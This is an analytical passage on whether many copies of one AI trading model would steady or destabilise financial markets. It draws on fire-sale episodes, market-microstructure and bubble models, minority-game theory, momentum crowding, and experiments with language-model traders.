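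Doubling the crowd from $10 billion to $20 billion more than triples the additional fall, from 0.9 to 3 percentage points. Halving leverage, or trading in a market four times as deep, removes most of it. Without borrowing there is no additional fall at all, even though every fund owns the same shares. (The formula ignores the fact that the funds have less left to sell after each round, so it overstates the larger totals. Following the rounds one by one gives 4.6% in the second row.)

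Selling can also link the prices of unrelated assets. Suppose the $10 billion crowd in the first row has half its money in a chipmaker and half in a supermarket chain, and the chipmaker's shares fall by 4%. The funds lose $200 million, as before, and must sell $600 million of shares. If they sell about $300 million of each company, the supermarket's price drops by 0.3% although its business has not changed. Kohli credits a 2013 paper by Cont and Wagalath with showing how distressed selling creates such correlations, and cites models in which losses spread between funds that hold the same assets. Selling like this could have spread losses from home loans to shares in August 2007.

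A correlation measured in calm months can therefore be a poor guide to a crisis. Two shares may have moved independently for years because nobody had to sell both at once.

### The forced sale of July 2026

A more recent case is Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner started in 2024. The fund invested in the AI boom by buying shares in companies that supply AI developers, such as the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk. It also bet against software companies such as Adobe.

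In July 2026, investors turned away from AI shares because they were worried about the industry's heavy spending and higher borrowing costs. Faber (2026) reported in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* that four of the largest holdings Aschenbrenner's fund had last disclosed fell by more than 35% that month. The software shares the fund had sold short rose sharply, and its banks wanted it to put up more cash or reduce its positions.

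Citadel, a much larger hedge fund firm, then bought most of the fund's listed shares. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that Citadel took only the part that the fund had financed with borrowed money. Calcalist, citing Reuters, valued the stock portfolio at roughly $16 billion. The fund lost about 67% in July, as NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* reported, but was still up around 80% for the year.

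Faber described the fund as having $24 billion, but *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) gave its peak assets in July as $45 billion and its reported leverage as up to 400%. Suppose the fund left its positions unchanged from the start of July. With starting leverage of four, a 25% fall in the portfolio would have wiped out its capital. If the portfolio instead fell by about 35%, like the holdings Faber listed, a 67% loss would imply starting leverage closer to two. This estimate is rough because the fund also had private investments and short positions.

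People chose these positions. The fund was AI-themed because of what it bought, and none of these reports attributes the losses to autonomous trading agents. Future Nexus' *The Real AI Risk Isn’t Superintelligence. It’s Sameness* (2026), an opinion piece, also attributes the trades to people, arguing that investors who had read the same essay borrowed to buy the same companies. Son gives this account some support, reporting that Aschenbrenner's online followers searched the fund's quarterly disclosures for clues about which AI shares to buy. Neither source measures how much money followed the fund, or how many other investors had to sell.

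It is also hard to tell how much the fund's trouble moved prices. AI shares had been falling for weeks before the sale to Citadel, so the trouble came at least partly from a decline that others had started. The fund's own selling may have deepened the decline, and so may traders who expected it to sell more.

Prices rose once the deal became known. Citadel stepped in at the third stage of the loop, so the borrowed part of the portfolio passed to a buyer that was under no pressure to sell it the same day. By late August, Citadel had sold about 80% of what it bought, according to *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio gathering huge profits* (Knab, 2026). Citadel had similarly bought the portfolio of Sowood Capital, a hedge fund that had lost more than half its value, in July 2007. That purchase did not prevent the turmoil of early August 2007.

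### Leverage, illiquidity and a trigger

Many investors can share a strategy for years without a crash. Khandani and Lo also ran their simulated stock strategy through August and September 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed. Forced selling spread through the bond market, and LTCM lost $550 million on August 21 alone. The simulated strategy gained 1% that day. Its largest daily loss in the two months was 1.6%, and it gained 6.6% the next day.

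Khandani and Lo offer three reasons why 1998 differed from 2007. Fewer firms in 1998 traded both bonds and market-neutral share portfolios, so a loss in one market was less likely to force a sale in the other. The funds that used the share strategies also had less money in them and probably borrowed less. Khandani and Lo think each reason may be partly right, but one pair of episodes is not enough to tell which mattered most.

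Leverage determines how much a fund must sell after a given loss, and illiquidity determines how far the sale moves the price. Khandani and Lo looked for signs of illiquidity in the monthly returns of share-trading hedge funds. When an asset is hard to sell, its price tends to adjust slowly, so one month's return helps to predict the next. They found that this pattern had become stronger since 2000, even though the funds traded in some of the most liquid markets. Fund managers could easily sell a few shares on a normal day, but they could infer little from this about what would happen if every similar fund sold at once.

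In both crises the trigger came from outside the shared strategy. In 2007 it was probably losses on home loans, and in 2026 a change of mood about AI spending. A supervisor who examined only the strategy the day before either crisis would have found nothing wrong with it.

Copies of a trading model make similar trades, but they don't necessarily add leverage or start the initial fall in price. A customer who trades with savings has a leverage of 1 and will never receive a margin call. An automatic selling rule can still force that customer to sell into a falling market, as portfolio-insurance formulas did to large institutions in October 1987. The copies could also start the fall themselves if they all misread the same headline and sold.

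## The case that identical traders steady prices

The funds that lost money in August 2007 probably sold because they had to, whatever they thought their shares were worth. Economists who expect copies to steady prices have in mind traders who are free to act on a correct estimate of fair value, and whose matching orders bring the price to that value.

### Competition between equally informed traders

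The standard theory starts from a model the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. One trader, called the insider, knows what a share will be worth when trading ends. Other investors buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the sum of all orders, so it cannot tell which came from the insider. It sets the price at its best estimate of the share's value given that sum.

If the insider buys a lot at once, the market maker raises the price of the remaining purchases. The insider therefore buys gradually, hiding among the random orders. The price moves towards the true value at a constant rate and reaches it only when trading ends.

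*Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) models several insiders who have the same information. An insider no longer profits from waiting, because the others will already have bought and raised the price. The insiders therefore compete aggressively, and most of what they know enters the price very quickly. As the time between trading rounds shrinks to zero, all of it enters immediately.

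The effect of numbers already appears in a single round. Let v be the true value, p₀ the opening price and c the price rise caused by each share bought. An insider who buys x shares while the others buy X in total expects a profit of

x × (v − p₀ − c(x + X))

This is largest when x = (v − p₀ − cX)/(2c). If there are N insiders and they all buy the same amount, X equals (N − 1)x, so each buys (v − p₀)/((N + 1)c). Together they raise the price by

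N/(N + 1) × (v − p₀)

A single insider moves the price from $100 to $105 on average when the share is worth $110. Nine insiders move it to $109, and 99 move it to $109.90. The price does not overshoot because each insider allows for what the others are buying. Copies of a trading model may or may not do this.

Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*, found that traders who dislike risk also use their information rapidly, because they want to buy before the price can move. Market makers protect themselves by making the price more sensitive to orders in the early rounds, so other investors who trade in those rounds get worse prices.

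Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, describes simulations by the economists Foster and Viswanathan in which insiders receive imperfect estimates of an asset's true value. The less alike the estimates were, the less the price revealed about that value. An insider whose estimate differs from the others' can learn from their trades, and so has a reason to let them trade first. Copies with the same estimate have nothing to learn from each other, so they have no reason to wait.

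However, this competition only brings the price quickly to whatever the insiders believe the share is worth. Suppose a hundred analysts each misjudge a share's value by about $10, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their estimates will be wrong by about $1. If a hundred copies all make the same $10 error, their average is still wrong by $10, and the price will reach that wrong value sooner. Varied traders know more between them, but the price takes longer to reflect what they know.

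### Bubbles and the problem of timing

Professional investors often recognise a bubble and stay in it. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overvalued in early 2000 but did not sell in time. He said he had thought the bubble would last a little longer.

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models this problem. A share price grows faster than the safe rate of interest, at first for good reasons. At a random date it passes fair value, but enthusiastic investors keep it growing at the same rate. Professional traders notice one after another, and none of them knows whether they noticed early or late. The bubble bursts once a certain fraction of them have sold, so each trader wants to hold on long enough to collect the gains but sell in time to avoid the loss.

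Let g be the growth rate of the price, r the safe rate, and β the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out. A trader who stays in earns an extra g − r per year while the bubble lasts, and loses β if it bursts. If h is the chance per year of a crash, it is time to sell when h × β reaches g − r. Abreu and Brunnermeier's solution for h gives the size of the bubble when it bursts:

β = (g − r) × (1 − e^(−ληκ))/λ

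Here η (eta) is the time between the first and last traders noticing the bubble, κ (kappa) is the fraction of traders who must sell to burst it, and λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which bubbles begin. In the table, the price grows 20 percentage points a year faster than the safe rate, a bubble begins after ten years on average, and κ is one half.

| Time from first trader noticing to last | Share of the price lost in the crash |
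|---|---|
| 4 years | 36% |
| 2 years | 19% |
| 1 month | 0.8% |
| 1 day | 0.03% |

When all traders notice at almost the same moment that a share is overpriced, each tries to sell before the others and the bubble hardly forms. Copies that receive the same news could detect the overpricing within minutes of each other. A copy that rates a share as overpriced also has good reason to infer that the other copies have done the same, whereas a human fund manager can only guess what other managers have concluded.

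Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that the professionals eventually recognise the bubble, and they were not writing about copies. Copies might instead be among the enthusiastic investors who keep the bubble going. The three models that Zhang recorded agreed on Buy for almost every stock in calm markets, which is a discouraging result for traders that are supposed to spot overpricing.

But in the model, a public event can cause a crash even if it contains no information about the share's value, as long as traders treat it as the moment to sell. A sudden drop in the price can have the same effect. If too few traders sell, the bubble survives, those who sold buy back, and the bubble is stronger for a while. Copies that respond alike to every headline would have many more occasions to sell together. This might keep bubbles small but make sudden drops more frequent.

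### Evidence from earlier trading programs

Trading programs were acting alike long before language models existed. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2012) studied a large electronic market where banks trade currencies with each other. The market's operator recorded whether a human or a computer placed each order. Between 2003 and 2007, the share of trading volume that involved a computer rose from almost zero to about 60% for euro-dollar and dollar-yen, and about 80% for euro-yen.

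The records did not include the programs themselves, so Chaboud and colleagues inferred how similar they were from who traded with whom. Traders who all want to buy at the same moment cannot trade with each other. On more than 95% of the days for which the comparison was possible, computers traded with each other less often than they would have if computers and humans had been matched at random, which suggests that the programs' strategies were more alike than those of human traders.

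Many of the programs were probably looking for the same mistake in prices. When the exchange rates between three currencies are inconsistent, a trader can make a profit by turning dollars into euros, the euros into yen, and the yen back into dollars. These opportunities became over 90% less frequent between 2003–04 and 2007. Chaboud and colleagues used minute-by-minute data to separate the effect of computer trading from other changes in the market, and found that computer trading reduced the number of opportunities. The number fell further when the computers' strategies were more alike.

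This case is very favourable to identical traders because their strategy is anchored. The profit disappears once the three rates agree, and the programs then stop. Computer trading also made prices more efficient on a more general measure, which is how well one five-second price change predicts the next. Prices were slightly less efficient on this measure when the programs were more similar, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

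The most volatile day for the dollar-yen rate was August 16, 2007. The yen jumped twice, and both times computers as a group were selling dollars and buying yen, while human-initiated orders were almost evenly balanced. Later that day, humans bought dollars and partly reversed the move. Many investors had borrowed in yen to invest elsewhere and were closing those positions in a hurry. The yen had jumped in similar episodes before computers could trade in this market, including a rise of more than 7% on one day in October 1998, so this kind of event can happen without them. In the journal version of the study, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) conclude that the correlation between programs does not seem to harm the market, "at least not on average".

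Evidence from shares is similar. In *The Competitive Landscape of High-Frequency Trading Firms*, Boehmer, Li and Saar (2017) studied 31 firms in Canada that trade at very high speed with their own money. They found three common strategies, followed by 14 firms that accounted for 79% of the group's trading volume. One looked like market making, another like exploiting price differences between exchanges, and the third like betting on short-term price moves.

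Boehmer and colleagues measured how similarly firms with the same strategy acted in each second of 30 trading days. When market makers acted more alike, prices moved less from one second to the next in 41 of the 52 stocks. A typical increase in similarity was associated with 4% to 18% lower volatility, depending on which activity they counted. They attribute this to competing market makers passing on information faster and charging less for their services.

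The measure reflects how active two firms are in the same stocks, not whether they trade in the same direction. Market makers normally offer both to buy and to sell, so many similar ones can make a market deeper without causing an imbalance in orders. Boehmer and colleagues also warn that their result describes normal conditions and may not hold in a crash.

Breckenfelder (2019), in *Competition Among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality*, reached the opposite conclusion. He compared markets with and without competition between high-speed firms, using a change in the minimum price step to separate the effects of competition from those of growth in high-speed trading. When the firms competed, they did more speculative trading, shares became harder to trade and short-term volatility rose. The two findings are compatible if similar traders steady prices when they act as market makers but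 not when they speculate. In all of these studies, the firms' programs could share a strategy without being copies of one another.

### The Federal Reserve's herding experiments

Traders can also end up acting alike by imitating each other. In economics, herding means ignoring your own information to follow the crowd, and it is one of the standard explanations for bubbles. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (September 2025), Federal Reserve System economists Hansen and Lee tested whether language models herd. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, using models in place of the people.

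1. A computer sets the value of an asset at either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and keeps it secret.
2. Each of eight traders decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing if they see a white signal, and what to do if they see a blue one. White suggests a value of 100 and blue a value of 0, and each is right 70% of the time.
3. The computer picks one trader, draws that trader's signal and carries out the matching decision. Everyone sees the trade but not the signal.
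4. A market maker adjusts the price, and the process repeats until all eight have traded.

In one version of the game, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal. The price reflects everything that earlier trades revealed, and traders always do best by following their own signals. In the other version, the market maker thinks the traders are unlikely to know anything, so the price moves too little after each trade. After several purchases in a row, buying can then be profitable regardless of a trader's own signal.

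Hansen and Lee averaged the results of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

| Decision | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal, price adjusts fully | 46% | 61% |
| Followed own signal, price adjusts slowly | 51% | 97% |
| Same trade whatever the signal, price adjusts fully | 19% | 9% |
| Same trade whatever the signal, price adjusts slowly | 12% | 0% |

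The models never followed the crowd. When they made the same trade whichever signal they received, they traded against the crowd. But this reflected poor judgement. In about two-thirds of their explanations, the models valued the asset from their own signal alone, at 70 after white and 30 after blue. In one game the price had fallen to 15.52 after a series of sales, and a model with a blue signal bought because the price was below 30. The earlier sales were evidence too, and a trader who took them into account would have valued the asset at about 7.

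In the version with slow price adjustment, herding would have been the better choice in 37% of the models' decisions, but the models never herded in those cases. Hansen and Lee then added a prompt meant to represent how a financial firm would tune a model for profit. With this prompt, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the same version, and their average winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency.

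The added prompt told the models when herding was the best choice, so the resulting change in behaviour shows that they can follow advice, not that a desire for profit makes them herd. Behaviour hardly changed when Hansen and Lee merely told the models to act as professional traders trained to maximise their firm's profits, or when each unit of currency was supposedly worth a million pounds.

A more serious limit for the question of copies is that each trader in the game draws a separate signal. Two traders' signals match 58% of the time (a correlation of 0.16), so traders who follow their own signals often trade in opposite directions. Copies that read the same headline have the same signal. If they all follow it, they all place the same order, even though none of them is herding by the economists' definition. Hansen and Lee say the effects of many investors using the same model are outside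 the scope of their study.

One of their variations does hint at what can happen when every trader is the same model. They swapped the usual colours, so that red meant good news and green meant bad, and stated this clearly in the instructions. In a quarter of all decisions, the models bought on bad news and sold on good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected. In a market made up only of copies of the older model, every trader would have traded the wrong way.

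### Language models in a simulated market

The simulation by Ross and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that copies steady prices, and also some of the strongest evidence against that view. They first measured how similarly different models trade. Seven models from several companies each chose trades in 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between price and fair value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its trading that responded to the gap and compared what was left.

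The remaining behaviour was clearly correlated. Combining the decisions of an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance of this part by only about half. More capable models were also more alike. Differences in capability, together with whether the two models came from the same company, explained 47% of the variation between pairs using one measure of capability and 58% using another. Coming from the same company made no clear difference by itself, so a customer who switches to a rival's equally capable model may gain little independence.

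These figures cover 21 pairs of models, but each of the seven models appears in six pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 21 separate observations. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model in each scenario, which removes much of the random variation between answers. Customers' agents normally act on a single answer, so their orders would be less alike than the averages.

Each run of the next experiment put copies of one model in a market for a single stock, alongside traders who placed random orders. Each copy received the recent prices, its own cash and share holdings, and an imprecise estimate of fair value. For all three models tested, the tracking error fell steadily as copies replaced random traders.

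| Model | Shares ordered per $1 of mispricing | Tracking error with copies only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The model that traded most aggressively on gaps between price and fair value kept the price closest to fair value. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, was the most cautious and did worst. With only three models, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it makes sense in a market where fair value jumps by $20 or $30 and traders have to move the price to the new value.

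This result supports the theory of competition between insiders, but the copies had a lot of help. They only had to trade towards a roughly correct estimate of the share's value, not work it out themselves. Random traders are also easy to beat because they ignore fair value. A harder test would compare the copies with an equally well-informed group of varied traders, which Ross and colleagues did not do.

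The last experiment kept the estimate of fair value but added eight pieces of market commentary every round. When the comments were harmless and mixed, every order the copies placed still pushed the price toward fair value. In the misleading version, all eight comments said that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use a lower one.

The copies then made prices less accurate. With only copies in the market, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders, and it grew as the copies' share of the market increased. When fair value jumped to $120, a copy that relied on the commentary would have estimated it at about $90 and sold at $105, when it should have bought. Only 68% of Gemini's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku and 42% for Claude Sonnet, the last of which is below the 50% expected by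 chance.

The commentary was unanimous, reached every copy in every round and came with an instruction, so it was much more extreme than an ordinary false headline. Even so, the copies had the right number throughout. Their tendency to act together on shared information produced both the best and the worst markets in the study.

The simulation also cannot test the most obvious worry about large numbers of copies, which is that adding more of them would push the price past fair value. Its price responds to the average order, not the total, so if every copy orders five shares, the price moves by the same amount with ten copies as with a thousand. In a real market, the thousand copies would send a hundred times as many orders to the same market makers. Ross and colleagues list the effect of population size among the questions still to be tested.

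## Whether the copies trade against price moves or with them

The copies that steadied prices in the simulation by Ross and colleagues traded towards an estimate of fair value. Many strategies use only past prices. A trader using one can sell after a rise, expecting it to reverse, or buy, hoping it will continue. In the minority game, players always do better by opposing the crowd, but in a market someone who buys early in a rise makes money because others buy later.

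### Three ways to score the same trade

Andersen and Sornette, in *The $-Game*, argue that investors compete to make money, not to be in the minority. They therefore score each trade by what happens to the price afterwards. Let a be +1 for a buyer and −1 for a seller, A the net order flow, and t the period of the trade. Three games then give three different payoffs:

- The minority game pays −a(t) × A(t).
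- The majority game, which rewards joining the crowd, pays a(t) × A(t).
- The $-game pays a(t) × A(t+1), so it depends on the next period's orders.

In this example, a market has a thousand traders, and the price rises by $1 when buy orders exceed sell orders by 200. A share starts at $100, and everyone who trades in a period gets the new price. The table gives a buyer's payoff in each period, and a seller's payoff is the same amount with the opposite sign.

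| Period | Buyers / sellers | Net order flow A | New price | Minority game | Majority game | $-game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 / 400 | +200 | $101 | −200 | +200 | +400 |
| 2 | 700 / 300 | +400 | $103 | −400 | +400 | −600 |
| 3 | 200 / 800 | −600 | $100 | +600 | −600 | depends on period 4 |

The first buyer pays $101 and has a share worth $103 one period later. This $2 gain corresponds to the +400 in the $-game, but the minority game scores it as a loss. Someone who buys in period 2 pays $103 and has lost $3 one period later, although the majority game scores the purchase as a success. The best plan is to trade with the crowd while the price has further to rise and against it at the turning point.

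Andersen and Sornette then simulated a market whose players chose their strategies by the $-game payoff. When players could add to their positions in every round, the price always rose without limit or fell to zero within a few hundred rounds. They attribute this to a "stubborn majority". If most players keep buying, the price rises, the shares they already own gain value, and the strategies that led them to buy score better. The market maker has to take the other side and bears the loss. Andersen and Sornette compare this to the booms before the 1929 crash and in technology shares in the late 1990s, when investors could borrow against gains they had not yet cashed in.

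Limiting each player to one position at a time weakened this loop, and the outcome then depended on how many past rounds the players remembered. The 101 players always made money at the market maker's expense when they remembered one round, but always lost when they remembered 11. By then their strategies were too varied for them to trade in the same direction. A longer memory would not give copies of one model this variety, since they would all interpret the history in the same way.

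Ferreira and Marsili, in *Real payoffs and virtual trading in agent based market models*, found that the result also depends on paper profits. Players in the $-game value a purchase at the next round's price, but they do not have to sell at that price. If everyone who buys in one round must sell in the next, and everyone who sells must buy, then A(t+1) equals −A(t), and the $-game payoff becomes −a(t) × A(t), the same as in the minority game. Ferreira and Marsili also had two equal groups take turns, one opening positions while the other closed them, and volatility still behaved much as it does in the minority game.

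In real markets, traders choose how long to hold. Challet's *Inter-pattern speculation* divides a trade into entering a position, holding it and leaving it. Entering and leaving are minority games, because a trader gets a better price when most others are going the other way. While holding the position, the trader profits if others keep pushing the price in its favour. Holding matters more the longer the position lasts. Market makers, who try to hold shares only briefly, therefore play something close to a minority game. An agent that buys shares for its customer and keeps them for months depends much more on later buyers.

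### Expectations that confirm themselves

Nobody knows the next period's orders when placing a trade, so traders have to act on what they expect. Marsili (2001), in *Market mechanism and expectations in minority and majority games*, showed that these expectations determine which game a market resembles. Suppose a trader expects the next net flow to be −φ times the current one, where φ (phi) is a fixed number. Putting this into the $-game payoff gives

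expected payoff = −φ × a(t) × A(t)

If φ is positive, the trader expects price moves to reverse, and the formula is the minority game's payoff multiplied by φ. If φ is negative, the trader expects moves to continue, and the formula becomes a majority game's payoff. In period 1 of the table, where A is +200, a trader with φ = 0.5 expects a net flow of −100 next and prefers to sell, while a trader with φ = −0.5 expects +100 and prefers to buy.

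Marsili also found that both expectations tend to come true. In simulations by Ferreira and Marsili, when many minority players share few strategies, net buying in one round tends to precede net selling in the next, so price moves reverse. Among majority players, buying tends to precede more buying. Traders in either market could therefore check their forecasts against the data and conclude that they had been right.

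This matters for copies because they are likely to start with the same expectation. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* notes that traders who all rely on one price history should converge on either a minority or a majority game, whereas real markets contain both kinds of trader because people keep revising their views. Yeung and Zhang report that the relative size of the two groups in a mixed market determines which behaviour sustains itself. If copies of one model did a large enough share of the trading, they could therefore tip the whole market towards their expectation.

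Minority players can cause large price swings when they crowd into the same strategies, but the swings reverse, and Challet points out that bubbles do not occur in minority games. *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets* describes a market of only trend followers, in which all players settle permanently on buying or permanently on selling. The price then keeps moving in one direction, even though the variance of net order flow is zero.

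A single trader can also switch between trading with price moves and trading against them. In *Generalized minority games with adaptive trend-followers and contrarians*, traders follow small imbalances and oppose large ones. Small imbalances therefore grow until traders oppose them, which limits the size of any bubble.

Papers on these games often call traders who expect reversals "fundamentalists", but in Marsili's formula these traders only oppose the latest move. Suppose good news raises a share's fair value from $100 to $120, and the price has reached $110. An anchored trader, who has an estimate of fair value, buys. A trader who opposes every rise sells, which keeps the price below fair value for longer. Copies that always trade against price moves could therefore lower volatility while increasing tracking error.

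### Why trend followers can overshoot

In *Presidential Address* (2009), the economist Jeremy Stein applies a similar distinction to professional investors. He gives two reasons to doubt that their growing dominance makes markets more efficient. One is leverage, because a fund that borrows may ignore how its forced sales would hurt others. The other is crowding in what he calls unanchored strategies, where a trader cannot know how many others are entering the same trade.

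Suppose good news justifies a rise from $100 to $110, and the price is at $104 when trend-following funds notice it. Each fund's purchases add another $1. If six funds buy, the price reaches $110, but if 12 buy, it reaches $116. An anchored trader would stop buying at $110 regardless of how many others were in the market. Trend followers can't tell from the price when to stop, because the rise caused by their combined buying looks like more of the trend. Even if they guess the number of buyers correctly on average, the price will overshoot whenever there are more buyers than usual.

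### Crowding in momentum strategies

Momentum is the best-known strategy of this kind. Momentum traders buy shares that have done well over roughly the past year and sell short those that have done badly. No record exists of how many investors follow the strategy, so Lou and Polk (2022), in *Comomentum*, inferred it from prices. Momentum traders buy many winning shares at once and sell many losing ones at once, which should make the shares in each group move together more than their businesses would explain.

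Lou and Polk calculated the measure in four steps:

1. At the end of each month, rank US shares by their returns over the past year, leaving out the latest month, and divide them into ten groups.
2. Take the weekly returns of the best and worst groups over that year, and remove the part that reflects a share's industry or common influences such as the overall market and company size.
3. Calculate how strongly each share's remaining returns correlate with those of the rest of its group.
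4. Average the results for the two groups. Lou and Polk call this number comomentum.

From 1965 to 2011, comomentum averaged 0.092 and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241. It tended to be higher after momentum strategies had been profitable and when hedge funds had more money to invest, which is what we would expect if it measures crowding.

Momentum's returns were 12.7% lower in the year after the most crowded fifth of the period than after the least crowded fifth, and another 13% lower in the second year. The strategy's gains lasted when few investors followed it, which suggests that they had moved prices towards fair value. When many did, the gains later reversed, as they would if the crowd had pushed prices too far. Crowded periods also preceded more volatile momentum returns and a greater risk of large losses.

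Shares may move together for reasons other than crowding, so Lou and Polk ran several checks. Comomentum did not predict momentum returns between 1927 and 1964, when institutions owned few shares and professional momentum trading was rare. After 1980, the later reversal was much stronger in shares with high institutional ownership. Leaving out the financial crisis years, 2008 and 2009, hardly changed the result. Lou and Polk acknowledge that some unknown risk could still explain the pattern, but this would be odd, since investors would be adding to their momentum positions just when these offered lower returns and more risk.

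Value investing gives the opposite result. Value investors buy shares that look cheap compared with measures of the company's worth, and their purchases raise the price, so the reason to buy weakens as more of them do it. Lou and Polk built a matching measure of crowding for value strategies, covalue, and found that high readings preceded higher long-run returns, not reversals. Their working paper, *Inferring Arbitrage Activity from Return Correlations*, also reports that covalue was higher when the price gap between cheap and expensive shares was wider, which suggests that value investors were most active when there was most mispricing to correct.

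Stein's argument depends on traders not knowing how crowded their strategy is, but knowing this may not stop them from destabilising prices. In Lou and Polk's theoretical model, momentum traders destabilised prices even when they knew exactly how much money was following the strategy. Each traded less when more money was following it, but not by enough to offset the extra money.

### Which way language models lean

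An early test found that language models follow trends when given only past returns. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, on more than a thousand past contests from a stock-ranking website. In each contest, people had ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do the following week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks from 12 weeks of returns, without seeing their names.

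Like the human players, GPT-4o favoured stocks that had recently risen, and gave last week's return the most weight. But stocks that do well in one week tend to do slightly worse in the next, even though gains over many months tend to continue. The stocks the model ranked higher tended to have lower returns afterwards. Research on these short-term reversals has been widely available for decades and may well have been in the model's training data, but the model's forecasts did not reflect it. Showing the model price charts instead of numbers made no real difference.

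Chen and colleagues also gave OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude a year of monthly S&P 500 returns and asked where the market would go over the next six months. Both models extrapolated from those returns to a similar extent, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.78. Customers who chose different models would therefore often have received similar forecasts, at least from these two.

In another test, GPT-4o predicted that individual stocks would return an average of 2.2% in the next month. They returned 1.15%, and the past monthly returns it had seen averaged 1.4%. It rarely predicted a loss. When ranking stocks, it also gave recent gains more weight than recent losses, whereas people did the reverse. If copies traded on such forecasts, they might amplify price rises more than price falls.

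It is unclear how strong the effect is. Kohli, who builds extrapolation into his simulated agents, cites Chen and colleagues for the claim that language models extrapolate about three times as strongly as people. Part of that gap could arise because the human figure for each stock is an average over many players, which varies less than one model's ranking from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues describe the human and model patterns as surprisingly similar.

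Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would turn to company fundamentals when prices looked wrong. They had 32 agents trade five large US stocks throughout 2024, using either past prices or company accounts. Every ten trading days, the agents could switch between the two. Half of the agents had prompts that made them sensitive to gaps between price and value, which should have moved them towards company accounts when the gaps were wide.

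These prompts had no significant effect with any of the four models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen 2.5 and a small version of Gemini 2.5. Prompts describing an aversion to losses did make all four more likely to keep their style after poor results. A comparison of 16 agents with 16 others could easily miss a moderate effect. The agents' reviews also focused on their holdings, their profits and the popularity of each style, so they had little information about mispricing to act on. The result gives customers a reason not to assume that an instruction to watch for overpriced shares will work.

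Other evidence suggests that the models tend not to follow trends. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Henning and colleagues, in which markets of language-model agents often looked "too rational" compared with experiments on people. In the Federal Reserve's herding game and the simulation by Ross and colleagues, the models mostly traded on an estimate of value rather than on the trend.

These experiments used different models and tasks, so they do not isolate what makes a model follow trends. They suggest that the information it receives matters a great deal. The models extrapolated when they saw only past returns, and mostly traded towards fair value when they had some basis for estimating it. The customer's instructions matter too. If a thousand people ask their agents to buy whatever is rising, those agents will all follow the trend, whatever the model would do by default. A broker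 could probably reduce trend-following by giving every agent an estimate of fair value, but any error in the estimate would then affect all of its customers at once.

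## Whether copies allow for their combined effect on prices

A copy can use an accurate estimate of fair value to decide whether to buy or sell, but not how much, because the right amount depends on how many other copies are placing the same order. If each copy ignores the others, their combined orders can push the price far past fair value, even though every copy's estimate is accurate. If the copies learn to trade less, they can leave the price too far from fair value, as a cartel would.

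### One underpriced share and many buyers

Suppose a share costs $100 and is worth $110, so it is underpriced by s = $10. N copies notice this at the same moment and each buys q shares. Every share bought raises the price by λ (lambda), which is one cent here, and all the copies pay the final price. Together they raise it by λNq, so each copy makes a profit of

q × (s − λNq)

The size of the order depends on what each copy assumes about the others.

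- If each copy allows only for its own effect on the price, it tries to maximise q × (s − λq). It therefore buys s/(2λ), which is 500 shares, and the price rises by Ns/2.
- If each copy correctly allows for what the others buy, the result is the competitive equilibrium that the insiders reached in Kyle's market. Each copy buys s/((N + 1)λ), and the price rises by sN/(N + 1).
- If the copies act as one trader, they buy s/(2λ) between them, and the price rises by s/2.

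The table gives the price rise in each case, with the number of shares per copy in brackets.

| Copies | Each allows only for itself | Competitive equilibrium | All act as one trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 (500) | $5 (500) | $5 (500) |
| 4 | $20 (500) | $8 (200) | $5 (125) |
| 100 | $500 (500) | $9.90 (9.9) | $5 (5) |

If four copies each allow only for their own effect on the price, together they push it to $120 and each loses $5,000. Each would have made $400 in competitive equilibrium, or $625 as part of a cartel.

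The $500 rise is unrealistic because it assumes that the hundredth order moves the price as much as the first. Under the square-root law, each copy would buy until its own order closed two-thirds of the gap, and N copies together would raise the price √N times as much. Four copies would raise it by about $13 and a hundred by about $67, so they would still overshoot.

Now let the copies look at the new price and apply the same rule again, selling if the share has become too expensive. Each round multiplies the gap between price and fair value by

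1 − N/2

A single copy halves the gap every time, and two copies close it at once. Three overshoot, but by less each round. With four copies, the price swings between $10 too low and $10 too high forever, and with five or more the swings grow. The price therefore settles only if there are fewer than four copies. (Under the square-root law, the limit is nine.)

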